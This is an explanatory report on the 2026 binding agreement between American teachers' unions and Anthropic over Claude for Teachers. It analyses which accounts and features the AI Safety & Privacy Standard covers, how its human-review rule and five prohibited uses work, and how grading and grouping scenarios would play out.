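# Teachers' authority over instruction and classroom AI safety in the AFT–Anthropic agreement

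## The agreement, its parties and Claude for Teachers

On 10 November 2026 two American teachers' unions, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and its New York City affiliate, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), announced a legally binding agreement with Anthropic, the company that develops the AI model Claude. The agreement concerns Claude for Teachers, a version of Claude that Anthropic offers free to staff in American K-12 schools (kindergarten to twelfth grade). AFT (2026) presented the agreement as a way to make standards of AI safety, privacy and transparency enforceable in "thousands of U.S. K-12 schools". Most of the terms deal with data, but some deal with teachers' authority, specifying which decisions a school may leave to software and what a person has to check before an AI output affects a student.

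Anthropic signed the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), a standing document that sets out ten principles and is open to any AI company willing to accept them. Microsoft had signed it two months earlier. Below, "the Standard" means the document itself, and "the Agreement" means the copy that Anthropic signed.

### The unions and the Academy

The AFT is the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, according to Fortune (2025). *Teachers unions sign binding AI safety and privacy agreement with Anthropic* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports that the union puts its membership at 1.875 million, including school support staff, university faculty, public employees and nurses as well as teachers. Randi Weingarten is its president. The UFT, led by Michael Mulgrew, is the AFT's largest affiliate. It has about 200,000 members and bargains for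 most of the nonsupervisory educators in New York City's public schools.

The Standard is a contract between an AI company and the National Academy for AI Instruction (the Academy), a training body that the AFT leads. Neither union is formally a party to it. Weingarten signed Microsoft's copy on the Academy's behalf and gave her title as president of the AFT. The distinction between the Academy and the AFT may matter little day to day, since the same people run both, but it affects who can enforce the terms.

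The AFT launched the Academy on 8 July 2025 with the UFT, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. It aims to teach educators how to use AI through workshops, online courses and in-person sessions at a site in Manhattan. The idea came from Roy Bahat, a venture capitalist and AFT member who was to join the Academy's board, and grew out of a partnership Microsoft formed in 2023 with the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The AFT set a target of 400,000 educators over five years, roughly a tenth of the country's teaching workforce, and promised all its members free access to training.

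According to CBS News's *Teachers union partners with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to launch AI-training academy*, the AI companies pledged $23 million for the academy: $12.5 million from Microsoft, $10 million over five years from OpenAI, and $500,000 from Anthropic for the first year. OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) divides the company's contribution into $8 million of direct funding and $2 million of engineering support, computing access and technical guidance.

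In return, the companies get a way into schools, which Fortune described as a chance to "win over students in the race for AI dominance". The AFT took some precautions. The Independent reported that educators design and lead the training, the sessions include tools from several companies, and the union owns the intellectual property. These conditions protect the content of the courses, but they do less about a problem that arose only in 2026, when the Academy became responsible for holding its own funders to a contract. The concern is greater for Microsoft, which pledged more than half of the total, than for Anthropic, whose known contribution is about 2 percent.

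### The product

Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers on 14 July 2026. OpenAI had released ChatGPT for Teachers the previous November, and Google and Microsoft already had K-12 versions of their assistants, as Langreo noted in *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers* (2026).

Claude for Teachers is for adults who work in schools. Claude users must be at least 18, and students cannot hold accounts, although a teacher can give a class a worksheet that Claude drafted. According to the law firm Shipman & Goodwin, classroom teachers, instructional coaches, specialists, interventionists, librarians, counselors and other certified staff qualify. Applicants sign up with a school email address and upload proof of employment, such as a school ID, a contract or a pay stub.

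Verified teachers get the paid-tier capabilities of Claude for free, along with several things that ordinary users do not have by default. One is a library of teaching skills, which are sets of instructions and references that Claude follows for a single task, such as planning a lesson or adapting a text for different reading levels. Another is a connection to Learning Commons, the education arm of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which supplies the academic standards of all 50 states and the smaller competencies beneath each standard. Anthropic also includes Claude Code and Cowork, which let Claude carry out a task on its own. For example, Claude can go through the day's exit tickets (short end-of-lesson checks) every afternoon at four and adapt the next day's plan.

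Benjamin Riley, who runs the think tank Cognitive Resonance, tried the product's ready-made lesson-planning prompt and told Langreo that it looked no different from what OpenAI and Google offered. Drew Bent, Anthropic's education lead, answered that teachers had asked for a tool closer to what they were teaching. He said the company had built the skills with Learning Commons and had teachers validate them.

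A more consequential complaint was that Anthropic had gone straight to individual teachers. Mark Racine, a former technology leader for the Boston public schools, welcomed the competition but objected that the company had chosen to "completely skip over the role of district leaders", who normally vet such tools. Amelia Vance of the Public Interest Privacy Center added that the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on student records, binds school districts, not software vendors. She said a vendor therefore cannot declare itself compliant, and a teacher can very rarely consent on a district's behalf to sharing student data.

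Anthropic made concessions on the use of student data. In the launch announcement, it had suggested that teachers upload student rosters, diagnostic data and attendance records. On 21 July it added a note that district and state policies determine whether and how teachers may use educational data in the product. On 28 August it rewrote the examples to use de-identified classroom data and stated that identifiable student information requires authorization from the school or district.

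On the same day it opened a second route. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026), an administrator verifies the school or district, accepts a set of K-12 terms and a student data privacy agreement, and then manages the staff's accounts centrally. Since then there have been individual accounts, which teachers open themselves, and district accounts, which a school or district controls. Both have much the same features and usage limits. They differ in who has agreed to what with Anthropic, which matters a good deal for the scope of the Agreement.

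### From Microsoft's signature to Anthropic's

The AFT had been working toward enforceable terms for some time. In 2024 it published a set of principles, "Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools". In May 2026 Weingarten called for an end to screens from kindergarten through second grade, a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools, and a ban on "social companion" chatbots for children under 16. New York City's public schools adopted a similar framework around the start of the school year, including a one-year ban on student use of AI in elementary, middle and most high schools, which Mulgrew supports. So the unions have pressed to keep AI away from younger students while training teachers to use it, and a product that only adults may use fits both positions.

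Weingarten and Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, signed the Standard on 7 September 2026 and announced it two days later. AFT called it the first agreement of its kind and said it followed "months of intense negotiations" in the absence of meaningful federal or state rules. Smith wanted the document to "have teeth", Sparks reported in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (2026). According to Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*, the company committed to offering the protections to every school district in the country from 1 November, and districts can add them to new or existing agreements.

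Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating at that point. Weingarten had said in the July launch announcement for Claude for Teachers that it was important that Anthropic was committing to the AFT's principles in the new product. Anthropic had thus taken public credit for the principles without a contract that bound it to them. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in September that the company had been working with the AFT on "shaping a gold standard for safety and privacy". "Anything less than legally enforceable provisions is simply a wish list," Weingarten said of such promises at the Microsoft announcement.

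The binding version came on 10 November. Modan reported in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (2026) that it took effect that day and applies to Anthropic's existing agreements with school districts. The Standard sets a two-year term from the date of signature, renewable only if both sides agree in writing. If the term began on 10 November, the Agreement would lapse in November 2028.

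In its release the AFT singled out three commitments, which NJTODAY.NEWS summarized the next day:

- Anthropic may use student data only for authorized educational purposes and may never sell it or use it for targeted advertising, while schools control how long the company keeps the data and when it deletes them.
- Educators remain in charge of instructional and other consequential decisions.
- Anthropic must provide plain-language information on how its AI products work, what data they collect and where they fall short.

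Weingarten described the contract as a way to reach a world in which technology "can never replace human judgment, relationships or responsibility". Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, said there was a need to "protect and enhance the deeply important work of teachers". Both sides put the teacher's role at the center of the announcement, but the wording about instructional decisions comes from the AFT's summary. The clause it summarizes is a rule on human review and is worded differently.

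Three days later, on 13 November, Anthropic extended free access for individual teachers through 30 July 2028. The original offer was one free year for anyone who signed up by the end of June 2027. The published offer for districts is still one free year for those that join by 30 June 2027, with charges for extra usage off unless an administrator opts in. Unless Anthropic extends the district offer too, free access for individual teachers will last longer than any district's guaranteed year. Bent told Langreo in July that his team has no revenue goals and hopes to keep the product free, but the Agreement does not require it to stay free.

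### The ten principles

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) runs to 29 pages in the copy Anthropic signed and 31 in the copy Microsoft signed. Both are labelled "September 2026, Version 1.0", and the preamble, the definitions and the opening of Principle 1 are identical apart from trivial differences of spelling. Some of the extra length in Microsoft's copy probably comes from material about Microsoft: an explanation of how it processes customers' data, notes on its certifications, and an exemption for two public-speaking tools from the list of prohibited data practices. The exemption is in an addendum meant for special considerations about each company that signs, so Anthropic may have exceptions of its own. After the opening of Principle 1, this report quotes Microsoft's copy, and Anthropic's wording may differ.

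The principles apply to a company's educational products, meaning generative AI services that it designs and markets mainly for education and supplies under an agreement with an educational entity. The beneficiary is the school customer, a US educational entity that licenses such a product (the Standard's term is "EDU Customer"). A signatory has to comply with all ten:

1. **Training:** no use of student or educator data to train AI models, with one narrow exception for safety and security.
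2. **Data minimization:** the company may collect only the data that the product strictly needs.
3. **Ownership:** prompts, files and AI outputs belong to the school customer and its students, and the customer can export or delete them.
4. **Human oversight:** AI may not make decisions for educators and students without meaningful human review or prior approval.
5. **Accountability:** the company must hold or pursue independent certifications, report data breaches within 72 hours and face contractual remedies.
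6. **Security:** encryption, restricted staff access and a yearly penetration test by outsiders.
7. **Families:** a plain-language guide and a list of common questions within 90 days.
8. **Equity and accessibility:** tools must work for students with disabilities and English learners, and the company must fund an independent study of how they perform.
9. **Changes and exit:** schools get notice of significant new features, can switch them off, and can leave with their data.
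10. **Long-term responsibility:** the bans on training with school data and on selling them outlast the contract.

Five of the ten principles (1, 2, 3, 6 and 10) are about data and its security. A teacher's authority over instruction rests mostly on Principle 4, which also contains the Standard's rules on harmful content, features that simulate friendship, and AI that takes actions for a user. Principle 9 is also relevant. It opens with "Educators, not vendors, decide how AI Provider Educational Products evolve in classrooms", but it gives the power to enable or disable new features to the school customer's administrators, so a classroom teacher who wants a feature turned on or off has to persuade them.

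The ban on training covers teachers' data as well as students'. The company may not use a teacher's uploaded lesson plans, prompts or the answers to them to develop or improve any AI model, even after removing identifying details. The ban also covers data the company collected before it signed. The exception allows the company to process the minimum data necessary to detect or prevent harm, such as self-harm, grooming, threats of violence or security breaches, and to improve the specific safety tools that do so. The company may also use a separate category, de-identified technical data about how people use the product, for debugging and product improvement but not for training generative models. That category depends on the data staying de-identified. Sparks cites research in which current AI models often re-identified people in anonymized data by combining background facts and writing style,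 though no one has yet run such a study on student data.

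## Which accounts and features the terms cover

Whether a teacher gets these protections depends on how the Standard defines an educational product and a school customer. The National Academy for AI Instruction requires an educational product to be "primarily designed and marketed for use by students, educators and administrators". Its users must also log in under an agreement between the educational entity and the AI company. A US educational entity becomes a school customer by licensing such a product. Neither definition mentions payment, so a free license appears to count.

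The definition then excludes "general-purpose productivity, collaboration, communication, search, cloud, development, or workplace-assistance products", even if schools license them. The list closely matches Microsoft's catalog, and Microsoft signed first, so the exclusion probably began as a way to keep Word, Teams and Azure out of the contract. It fits Anthropic less well because Claude is a general-purpose assistant, and Claude for Teachers is largely Claude with teaching materials added. But the AFT named Claude for Teachers when it announced the Agreement, and excluding it would leave the Agreement covering almost nothing. The exclusion matters more for particular plans and tools than for Claude for Teachers as a whole.

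### District accounts and individual accounts

A district account fairly clearly meets both definitions because the product is for school staff, teachers log in through the district's sign-in system, and the district has accepted Anthropic's K-12 terms. A district could still fall outside the Standard by choosing a different plan. In July, before the district version existed, Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude for Teachers* directed administrators who wanted central control to the discounted Claude for Nonprofits plan, which is not primarily an educational product. A district that followed this advice and stayed on that plan probably cannot claim the protections.

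A teacher's individual account is not an educational product in the Standard's sense, and the teacher is not a school customer, because no educational entity has agreed to terms for the account. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service* can bind either a school or a teacher, but a teacher needs authority to accept them for a school. Ordinary teachers therefore accept them on their own behalf.

A teacher with an individual account could still argue for protection by citing the Standard's guiding principle of protecting students, families and educators "when in doubt". That principle only helps where the wording is unclear, and the requirement of an agreement with the educational entity is fairly clear. The K-12 terms offer a more promising argument. Under those terms, if a teacher's school has a separate written agreement with Anthropic, that agreement governs the company's relationship with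 the teacher. A teacher who kept an individual account could then argue that any protections in the school's agreement also apply to that account. Anthropic's help page *Claude for Teachers* describes a narrower rule, in which the district's terms govern a teacher's use "within that organization".

The Academy can also be a school customer when it licenses an educational product, and under the Standard its educators are part of the Academy. A teacher could therefore have the Standard's full protection when using an Academy-licensed account at a workshop, but lose it when using an individual account at home.

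Individual accounts still have some protection. The K-12 terms forbid Anthropic from training models on a teacher's content, and Anthropic's accompanying *U.S. K-12 Data Processing Agreement* (2026) bans the sale of student data. The data agreement is stricter than the Standard on some points. For example, it requires Anthropic to report a security breach within 48 hours, while the Standard allows 72.

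The K-12 terms themselves leave a gap on Principle 4, because they neither ban companion-style features nor prohibit AI from making decisions without human review. They make the customer responsible for evaluating outputs, "including where human review is appropriate". On an individual account, this leaves human review up to the teacher.

### Who may share student data

The critics who spoke to Langreo in July objected to the individual plan, the only one available at the time. Mark Racine's complaint that Anthropic had skipped district leaders was partly about security. He said district technology staff had been trying to make teachers think twice before uploading data to outside tools, while Anthropic was encouraging them to upload it. He wanted companies to pull back from "bottom-up, ground-up marketing" to teachers. TCEA's *Claude for Teachers Is Free for a Year But I Have Questions*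 noted in August that the individual plan doesn't let a district manage members centrally, so the district may not know which of its teachers have accounts.

Amelia Vance's objection that teachers can rarely consent to sharing student data is based on FERPA. She said a district has to tell the company which exception in the law allows it to receive student information, or whether it needs parents' consent.

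Under the K-12 terms, customers who are subject to FERPA warrant that they have the authority to designate Anthropic a "School Official", the status that lets a contractor receive student records. On an individual account the customer is the teacher, so if Vance is right, most teachers who upload identifiable records without district approval would be warranting authority they do not have. Customers also agree to defend Anthropic against third-party claims over the data they submit, which could include a parent's claim. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026) removes that duty for public schools and districts where state law prohibits it, but the addendum does not apply to individual accounts. State privacy law may add other duties, as Shipman & Goodwin's *Anthropic Launches Free Claude for Teachers AI Tool* warned districts in Connecticut.

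Drew Bent of Anthropic replied in July that teachers should always follow district policy and that a district version was coming. That version and the de-identified examples followed in August. Anthropic now tells teachers with individual accounts to leave out identifiable student information unless their school or district has authorized them to decide on its use.

This largely meets Vance's objection, although it relies on teachers to read the guidance and remove identifying details themselves. It only partly meets Racine's, because teachers can still sign up without their district, and a district gains control over their accounts only if it sets up its own organization.

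### Moving to a district account

A teacher cannot set up school or district access alone. According to Anthropic's *Set up Claude for Teachers for your school or district*, an authorized administrator applies with a school email address and accepts the K-12 terms, the Public Sector Addendum and the data processing agreement. Goodstack, the company that also verifies individual teachers, confirms the administrator's affiliation. The administrator then proves control of the district's email domain, connects the district's sign-in system and starts a 30-day migration. Anthropic notifies everyone with a Claude account on that domain, including people who never signed up for Claude for Teachers.

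In August, Anthropic described this "domain capture" as moving verified teachers into the managed account, but each teacher has to act. Teachers can transfer what the system allows or start fresh. If they do neither, Anthropic closes the old account at the deadline and deletes it and its data. A teacher who overlooks the notice could lose months of lesson plans, so Anthropic advises districts to have teachers export their work first. A new organization is initially limited to 500 seats, so a large district has to request more before it begins.

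| | Individual account | District account |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the K-12 terms | The teacher | The school or district, once for all staff |
| Who controls the data | The teacher | The school or district |
| Who chooses the connectors | The teacher | Administrators, who start with none switched on |
| Whether the district can read chats | No | Yes, if its primary owner turns on the Compliance API |
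| Public Sector Addendum | Does not apply | Applies to public schools and districts |
| Fit with the Standard's definitions | Poor | Good |

Both kinds of account are now free through 30 July 2028, according to Anthropic's help pages, so the move does not affect the price. This period replaces the single year in the August offer to districts.

Moving to a district account has drawbacks as well as benefits for a teacher. The district account fits the Standard, but it also lets the employer read or delete the teacher's chats, files and projects. The move also changes who owns the outputs, because the K-12 terms assign them to the customer, which is the teacher on an individual account and the district on a district account. This clause settles ownership only between the customer and Anthropic, and a teacher's employment contract may assign ownership differently. A teacher who wants help thinking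 through a disagreement with the principal might reasonably prefer an individual account, which the Standard does not cover.

### Claude Code, Cowork and connectors

Even on a district account, the Standard may not cover some of the tools. Claude Code is a programming tool, and Cowork handles multi-step jobs such as producing a full set of lesson materials. Anthropic offers both well beyond schools, and on their own they closely resemble the "development" and "workplace-assistance" products that the definition excludes. But Anthropic also markets them to teachers with classroom examples, which makes them look like educational features when they are considered part of Claude for Teachers.

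The terms can be read to include or exclude Code and Cowork. The definition covers "services or features", which suggests that each feature has to qualify by itself. But Principle 4 regulates AI that sends messages, submits work or changes settings, and Principle 9 requires notice of new autonomous features. Anthropic relies on Code and Cowork for this kind of work, so excluding them would leave those rules with little to regulate in Claude for Teachers. Including them seems the better reading, but a district that wants certainty should name both tools in its own agreement.

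The parties may clarify the point. The National Academy for AI Instruction included a form in the copy that Microsoft signed, on which the Academy and the company record, within 90 days, the educational product's name, intended users and authorized uses. The form governs only the Academy's own use, but an equivalent entry for Anthropic would show what Anthropic and the Academy think the product includes.

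The K-12 terms more clearly exclude connectors, which link Claude to another company's service, such as MagicSchool or Canva. Under those terms, features that third parties make available through Claude "are not Services", and Anthropic accepts no responsibility for them. The Standard makes an AI company responsible for its subprocessors, the outside firms that handle data on its behalf. Sparks gave Khanmigo and PowerSchool as examples of third-party vendors whose data handling would have to meet the security rules. But the K-12 data processing agreement counts a firm as a subprocessor only if Anthropic engages it, and a teacher or district, not Anthropic, decides to connect MagicSchool or Canva.

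Anthropic's terms cover a worksheet while it is in Claude, but Canva's probably apply once the Canva connector has passed it on. A district that wants equivalent protection has to get it from each connected company. It is less clear whether Anthropic's terms cover the Learning Commons connector, because another organization runs it but Anthropic presents it as a core part of Claude for Teachers. Read literally, the K-12 terms could exclude it too.

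### Automatic or on request

An account that fits the definitions may still not be covered, because the AFT and the signed document differ on how coverage begins. According to the union's release, as reported by NJTODAY.NEWS, the Standard "automatically applies" to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. The document Anthropic signed requires the company to follow the ten principles for a school customer "who has opted in". Anthropic must make the protections available on request within 90 days of the effective date, through a process that is easy to find and use. Once a district asks, Anthropic must "work diligently" to add the terms to that district's agreement.

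Sparks (2026), in *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude*, reported that Anthropic "will allow districts more contract protections", which is closer to the opt-in reading. When Microsoft signed in September, the AFT said that districts "can incorporate" the protections. Either the union obtained something stronger from Anthropic, or it described the same arrangement more generously the second time. The latter is quite possible, since press coverage of the Microsoft deal also said standards "will apply to existing contracts", although districts had to add them.

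Coverage could still be automatic. Anthropic might have promised to treat every existing district customer as having opted in, and it could keep that promise by rewriting the K-12 terms those districts accepted. Under its Public Sector Addendum, however, any change to a customer's rights is "material," and a material change in the middle of an order term needs mutual written agreement. Few districts would refuse better terms, but they would still have to agree to them. Without such a change, a district would also struggle to rely on the Standard, because the K-12 terms are, by their own wording, the entire understanding between the customer and Anthropic.

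At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's K-12 terms did not mention the Standard, the AFT or the Academy, and the setup guide for districts contained no step for requesting the protections. Since July, Anthropic has added to its data processing agreement a promise to delete student data at the customer's request and a ban on using that data for targeted advertising. Both additions match commitments that the AFT announced in November, but Anthropic could also have added them for the August launch of the district version, and their date is unclear. None of the changes to the agreement concerns human review.

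Anthropic's 90-day deadline has not passed. It falls on 8 February 2027 if the Agreement took effect on 10 November. A district that wants the protections in its contract can write to Anthropic now, without waiting for a published process, because the Standard allows districts to make the request at any time.

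## Which decisions must stay with educators

When a district's contract includes the Standard, Principle 4 governs which decisions AI may make. The National Academy for AI Instruction states there that AI tools "do not replace human judgment". No covered AI system may make decisions for a school customer's educators and students "without allowing for meaningful human review or prior approval". The AFT's claim that educators stay in charge depends mostly on this requirement. Principle 4 also prohibits five uses, such as automated grading without human review, but these prohibitions bind fewer people than their wording suggests.

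### What the human review rule requires

The rule binds the AI company, because the company is the party that signs. "Allowing for" review means building the product so that a person can step in, but the rule doesn't require anyone to do so. Anthropic would be in breach if Claude wrote grades straight into a district's gradebook, with no point at which a teacher could see or change them. It would comply if Claude showed the teacher a list of suggested grades, even if the teacher copied them all into the gradebook without reading them.

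Claude for Teachers meets this requirement almost by default when a teacher uses it as a chat assistant, because Claude returns text that doesn't affect a student until the teacher acts on it. The requirement matters more when Claude works on a schedule or through a connected service.

Under Principle 5, the company's commitments place no obligation on the school customer and do not require it to change its existing practices. A district can therefore add the Standard to its contract and still let teachers use AI output without reading it, and neither the district nor the company will have broken the Standard.

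The word "meaningful" might have narrowed this gap, but the Standard does not define it. A definition could have settled how much of a student's work the reviewer has to read, whether the reviewer needs to know the subject, and whether anyone has to keep a record. Other parts of Principle 4 help a little by requiring the company to publish a plain-language explanation of how its products generate outputs and where they are known to fail, and by requiring the product to warn users that outputs may be incorrect. A company that withheld this information would have trouble arguing that it had allowed for meaningful review, but publishing it would provide a fairly good defense regardless of what teachers then did.

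"Prior approval", the alternative to review, is even looser, because the Standard does not specify who must approve or how often. It could mean that a person approves each decision before it takes effect, or that a teacher who tells Claude in September to mark every exit ticket until June has approved all the marks in advance. The stricter reading fits better with the statement about human judgment and with the Standard's guiding principle of protecting students and educators when in doubt, but a company could defend the looser one. The company could also argue that review may come after a decision takes effect, since only approval has to be "prior", and that a chance to correct a grade later is enough.

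In September the AFT announced that under the Standard "AI cannot make decisions without human oversight", and Fortune reported that companies could not let AI make decisions without a human reviewing them. Both descriptions are stronger than the rule itself, which requires only that a human have the chance to review. The wording of the November summary, as NJTODAY.NEWS reported it, was stronger still, with educators to "remain in charge of instructional and other consequential decisions".

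The AFT's summary differs from the rule in several ways. The rule requires a human reviewer but not necessarily an educator, so a data manager in the district office could do the review. The rule also does not mention instruction. Being in charge normally includes choosing the question and deciding whether to use AI at all, but a reviewer may only be able to accept or reject an answer. The rule is broader than the summary in one respect, because it covers every kind of decision and the AFT mentioned only consequential ones. Anthropic's copy may be worded differently, but the AFT was probably simplifying for a press release.

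The simplified claim that teachers are in charge fairly describes how Claude mostly works today. A teacher who types a request and keeps half of the answer is in control in the ordinary sense. But that control comes more from how Anthropic designed the product than from the contract.

### The five prohibited uses

The Academy promises to teach educators that they cannot use AI for any of the following, with "no exceptions":

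- automated grading without human review
- automated disciplinary decisions or recommendations that rest on AI analysis of a student's or educator's behavior
- automated placement decisions, including course selection, ability grouping and special education referrals
- emotional or psychological assessment of students or educators
- surveillance of students or educators to predict their behavior

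Only the grading item mentions human review, so a teacher may grade with AI if a person reviews the result. The discipline item includes recommendations, so a dean may not ask Claude to analyze a student's incident log and recommend a punishment, even if the dean then considers the case carefully and decides on something else.

The item on emotional and psychological assessment is broader still, because it is not limited to automated assessment. Read literally, it would stop a school counselor, who can have a Claude for Teachers account, from asking Claude whether a student's journal entries suggest depression. The ban on surveillance applies only to monitoring for certain purposes, so it may not cover monitoring for other reasons, such as finding out who leaked a test.

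The prohibitions on discipline, psychological assessment and surveillance cover educators as well as students. A principal who had Claude read teachers' emails for signs of unhappiness, to predict who would quit, would be violating two of the five prohibitions.

The passage is firmly worded, but it places a duty only on the Academy, which "will instruct" educators about the five uses. It does not require Anthropic to make Claude refuse requests for those uses, and it does not bind teachers, who have not signed anything. A teacher who never takes an Academy course may never hear of the list, and the Academy aims to train only about a tenth of the country's teachers.

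There are sensible reasons for this arrangement. Once a grade leaves the chat, Anthropic cannot tell whether a teacher checked it, so it could hardly guarantee that teachers would review every grade. The AFT also had little reason to make its own members liable for misusing the software in a contract with a technology company. Training is a reasonable way to influence how teachers use a tool, but it is much weaker than the word "prohibited" implies.

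Other parts of the Standard do bind the company on some of the same subjects. A grading or placement feature that did not allow human review would break the opening rule of Principle 4. Under Principle 2, the company needs a school customer's explicit written approval before it tracks behavior, builds long-term profiles of students or educators, or collects biometric data, which includes "emotional inference". These limits apply to what the company itself does with data, so they would not stop a teacher from pasting in a student's messages and asking what mood the student was in.

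The Standard also comes close to providing a technical block. It requires the company to let school customers enable or disable its educational products, taking account of grade level, age and use case. A district could therefore turn off a separate grading tool. But in a chat assistant, grading is one of many things a user can request, so the district may only be able to turn off the whole product.

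### The Academy's own use of Claude

Addendum A and Addendum D put parts of the list into paperwork, but only for products that the Academy itself uses. The Academy and the company use Addendum A to record the product's authorized uses. The form already lists automated grading without review, disciplinary decisions, companion-style interactions with students, and autonomous actions without approval as prohibited uses, and it has a blank space for others.

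The printed entries only partly match the list in Principle 4. They omit placement, psychological assessment, surveillance and disciplinary recommendations. Unless the parties write these in, the form will cover less than the Academy has promised to teach.

The form may, however, bind Anthropic in a way that the list does not. The completed addendum becomes part of the agreement, and under Principle 4, AI systems "must not act beyond their defined scope, permissions, or authorized limits". If the form rules out autonomous action-taking and Claude takes an unapproved action in an Academy workshop, the Academy could argue that Anthropic has broken the contract. The argument is weaker for grading, because the teacher would normally be the one misusing Claude.

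The Academy's privacy officer must complete the checklist in Addendum D before a pilot with real data, a full rollout or the activation of a materially new feature. One item is to train educators on approved uses, "prohibited high-risk uses", human review, the product's limits and how to report concerns. The annual review adds retraining on new features and changed practices. The checklist does not set a length for the training or require a test of what educators have learned.

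A district has no such duty. It could copy both documents, but Addendum A would be more useful because a district can write its own list of prohibited uses into a policy that its staff must follow.

### Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) has separate rules on human review, and for a few decisions they are stricter than the Standard. The policy took effect on 12 November, two days after the AFT announced the Agreement. The Anthropic K-12 terms incorporate it, so it applies to both individual and district accounts, whether or not the Standard does.

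The policy has a category of "High-risk AI Recommendations" in areas such as medicine, employment and education. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" such a recommendation before anyone acts on it. The Standard also calls for meaningful review, but Anthropic sets conditions for it. The reviewer must have the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field and the authority to change it, and remains responsible for the result. Whoever makes the decision must also tell the person affected that AI played a part. The Standard has no equivalent rule on telling students that AI helped decide their grades.

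The policy covers the five prohibited uses unevenly:

| Prohibited use | What the usage policy requires |
|---|---|
| Automated grading | Human review of exams and assessments that determine admission, graduation, licensure or certification, except multiple-choice tests |
| Automated discipline | Human review before suspending or expelling a student, finding academic misconduct, or evaluating or disciplining an employee |
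| Automated placement | No specific rule on course selection, ability grouping or special education referrals |
| Emotional or psychological assessment | No systems for inferring emotions, except for medical or safety reasons; human review when assessing a mental health condition |
| Surveillance | No tracking of people's communications, movements or online activities without their consent |

The policy's education entry also covers ranking or rejecting applicants, which could matter to a selective public school. The rule on academic misconduct will probably come up more often. If a teacher asks Claude whether a student cheated on an essay and relies on the answer to make a formal finding, the teacher has to review the answer properly and tell the student that AI was involved.

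The employment entry may matter more to teachers than anything in Principle 4. If a principal bases a teacher's evaluation on Claude's assessment, a qualified person has to review the assessment first, and the principal has to tell the teacher that AI was used. The policy exempts internal drafting and summarizing that does not amount to the final recommendation, so a principal who only uses Claude to tidy up observation notes does not have to tell the teacher.

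These duties fall on the users. Anthropic can warn, suspend or cut off a customer that ignores them, and its automatic safeguards block some outputs. But it does not promise that Claude will refuse to grade a graduation exam for a teacher who plans to skip the review. Some public districts may not yet have to follow every part of the new version, because under the Public Sector Addendum, material changes do not take effect in the middle of an order term unless the district agrees to them. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, which suggests that few would be delayed.

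The policy adds little for everyday school decisions. Its education entry does not list ordinary grades, reading groups or special education referrals, so the K-12 terms still leave their review to the customer's judgment. Those terms do require a district to tell its staff not to rely on factual claims in Claude's output without checking them independently.

### Drafting a lesson

Suppose a fourth-grade teacher has a district account, and the district has added the Standard to its contract. The teacher asks Claude for a lesson on comparing fractions, with an exit ticket and an answer key, a use Anthropic recommends. The teacher decides whether to teach the lesson. Only the opening rule of Principle 4 applies, and Anthropic complies by giving the teacher a draft to accept, change or discard. Lesson planning is not among the five prohibited uses, and the usage policy does not treat it as high-risk.

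What counts as a decision is less clear. A lesson plan contains dozens of choices, such as which fractions to compare first, whether to use a number line and which mistakes to anticipate. If each choice is a decision, meaningful review would consider most of them, but a quick read may be enough if the only decision is whether to use the lesson. The Standard supports either view, and Anthropic complies under both because the teacher can review the whole draft.

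Principle 4 also does not protect the teacher from the district. If the district's curriculum office generated the same lesson with Claude, reviewed it and told every fourth-grade teacher to use it, that would satisfy the rule. A human would have reviewed the AI's work, even though the classroom teacher made none of the decisions. Any protection would have to come from the teacher's employment contract or the district's own policies.

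### Scoring 30 essays

The teacher next uploads 30 essays without names, along with a rubric, and asks Claude for a score and a comment on each. The opening rule applies to Anthropic, while the prohibition on automated grading without human review applies to the teacher only as something the Academy teaches. Anthropic has met its obligation once Claude's scores appear on the screen, and whether the teacher or Claude decides the grades depends on what the teacher does with the scores.

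The teacher could read every essay before looking at Claude's score, read only the comments, check five essays and trust the rest, or just scan the scores. The Standard does not establish which of these counts as human review. At three minutes an essay, reading all 30 takes an hour and a half, which is much of the time the teacher hoped to save. Scanning the scores takes about a minute, but it is hard to call that meaningful review, since a teacher who has not seen an essay has no basis for changing its score. Checking five essays is more defensible, but it leaves 25 students with grades that no person has compared with their work.

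Two Australian universities set different limits on using AI in assessment. As Biranchi Poudyal explained in Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval*, the University of Melbourne lets staff use AI to help evaluate students' work if they review its output and remain responsible for the academic judgment. The University of Sydney prohibits AI-driven marks in summative assessment, the kind that counts toward a final result, but permits approved AI tools for formative assessment and feedback.

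Melbourne's rule resembles the Academy's and is equally unclear about how much review is enough. Sydney's is easier to apply because staff only have to check whether a mark counts, not judge the quality of a review. A district that finds "human review" too vague could adopt Sydney's rule and use Claude only to comment on drafts.

The usage policy also bases its requirements on the stakes, but its threshold is much higher. If the essays were part of an exam that determined graduation, a qualified person would have to review the scores, and the students would have to know that AI had helped produce them. An ordinary essay in a course that a student needs for graduation is a borderline case, because it contributes to the outcome but probably does not "determine" it.

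According to The Decoder's *Anthropic opens Claude for Teachers with a promise not to train models*, teachers can set recurring tasks, such as daily assessment reviews, to run automatically. A teacher who sets one up has arguably approved it in advance, which may satisfy the opening rule. But the prohibition on automated grading has no exception for prior approval, so the teacher still has to review any scores that count toward a grade.

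### Reading groups and reading levels

Suppose the teacher gives Claude diagnostic scores for 24 students, identified by number, and asks it to sort them into three reading groups. The Academy names ability grouping as an example of automated placement, so this request is closer to a prohibited use than scoring essays is. If the teacher groups the students according to Claude's list without checking it, Claude has decided the placement.

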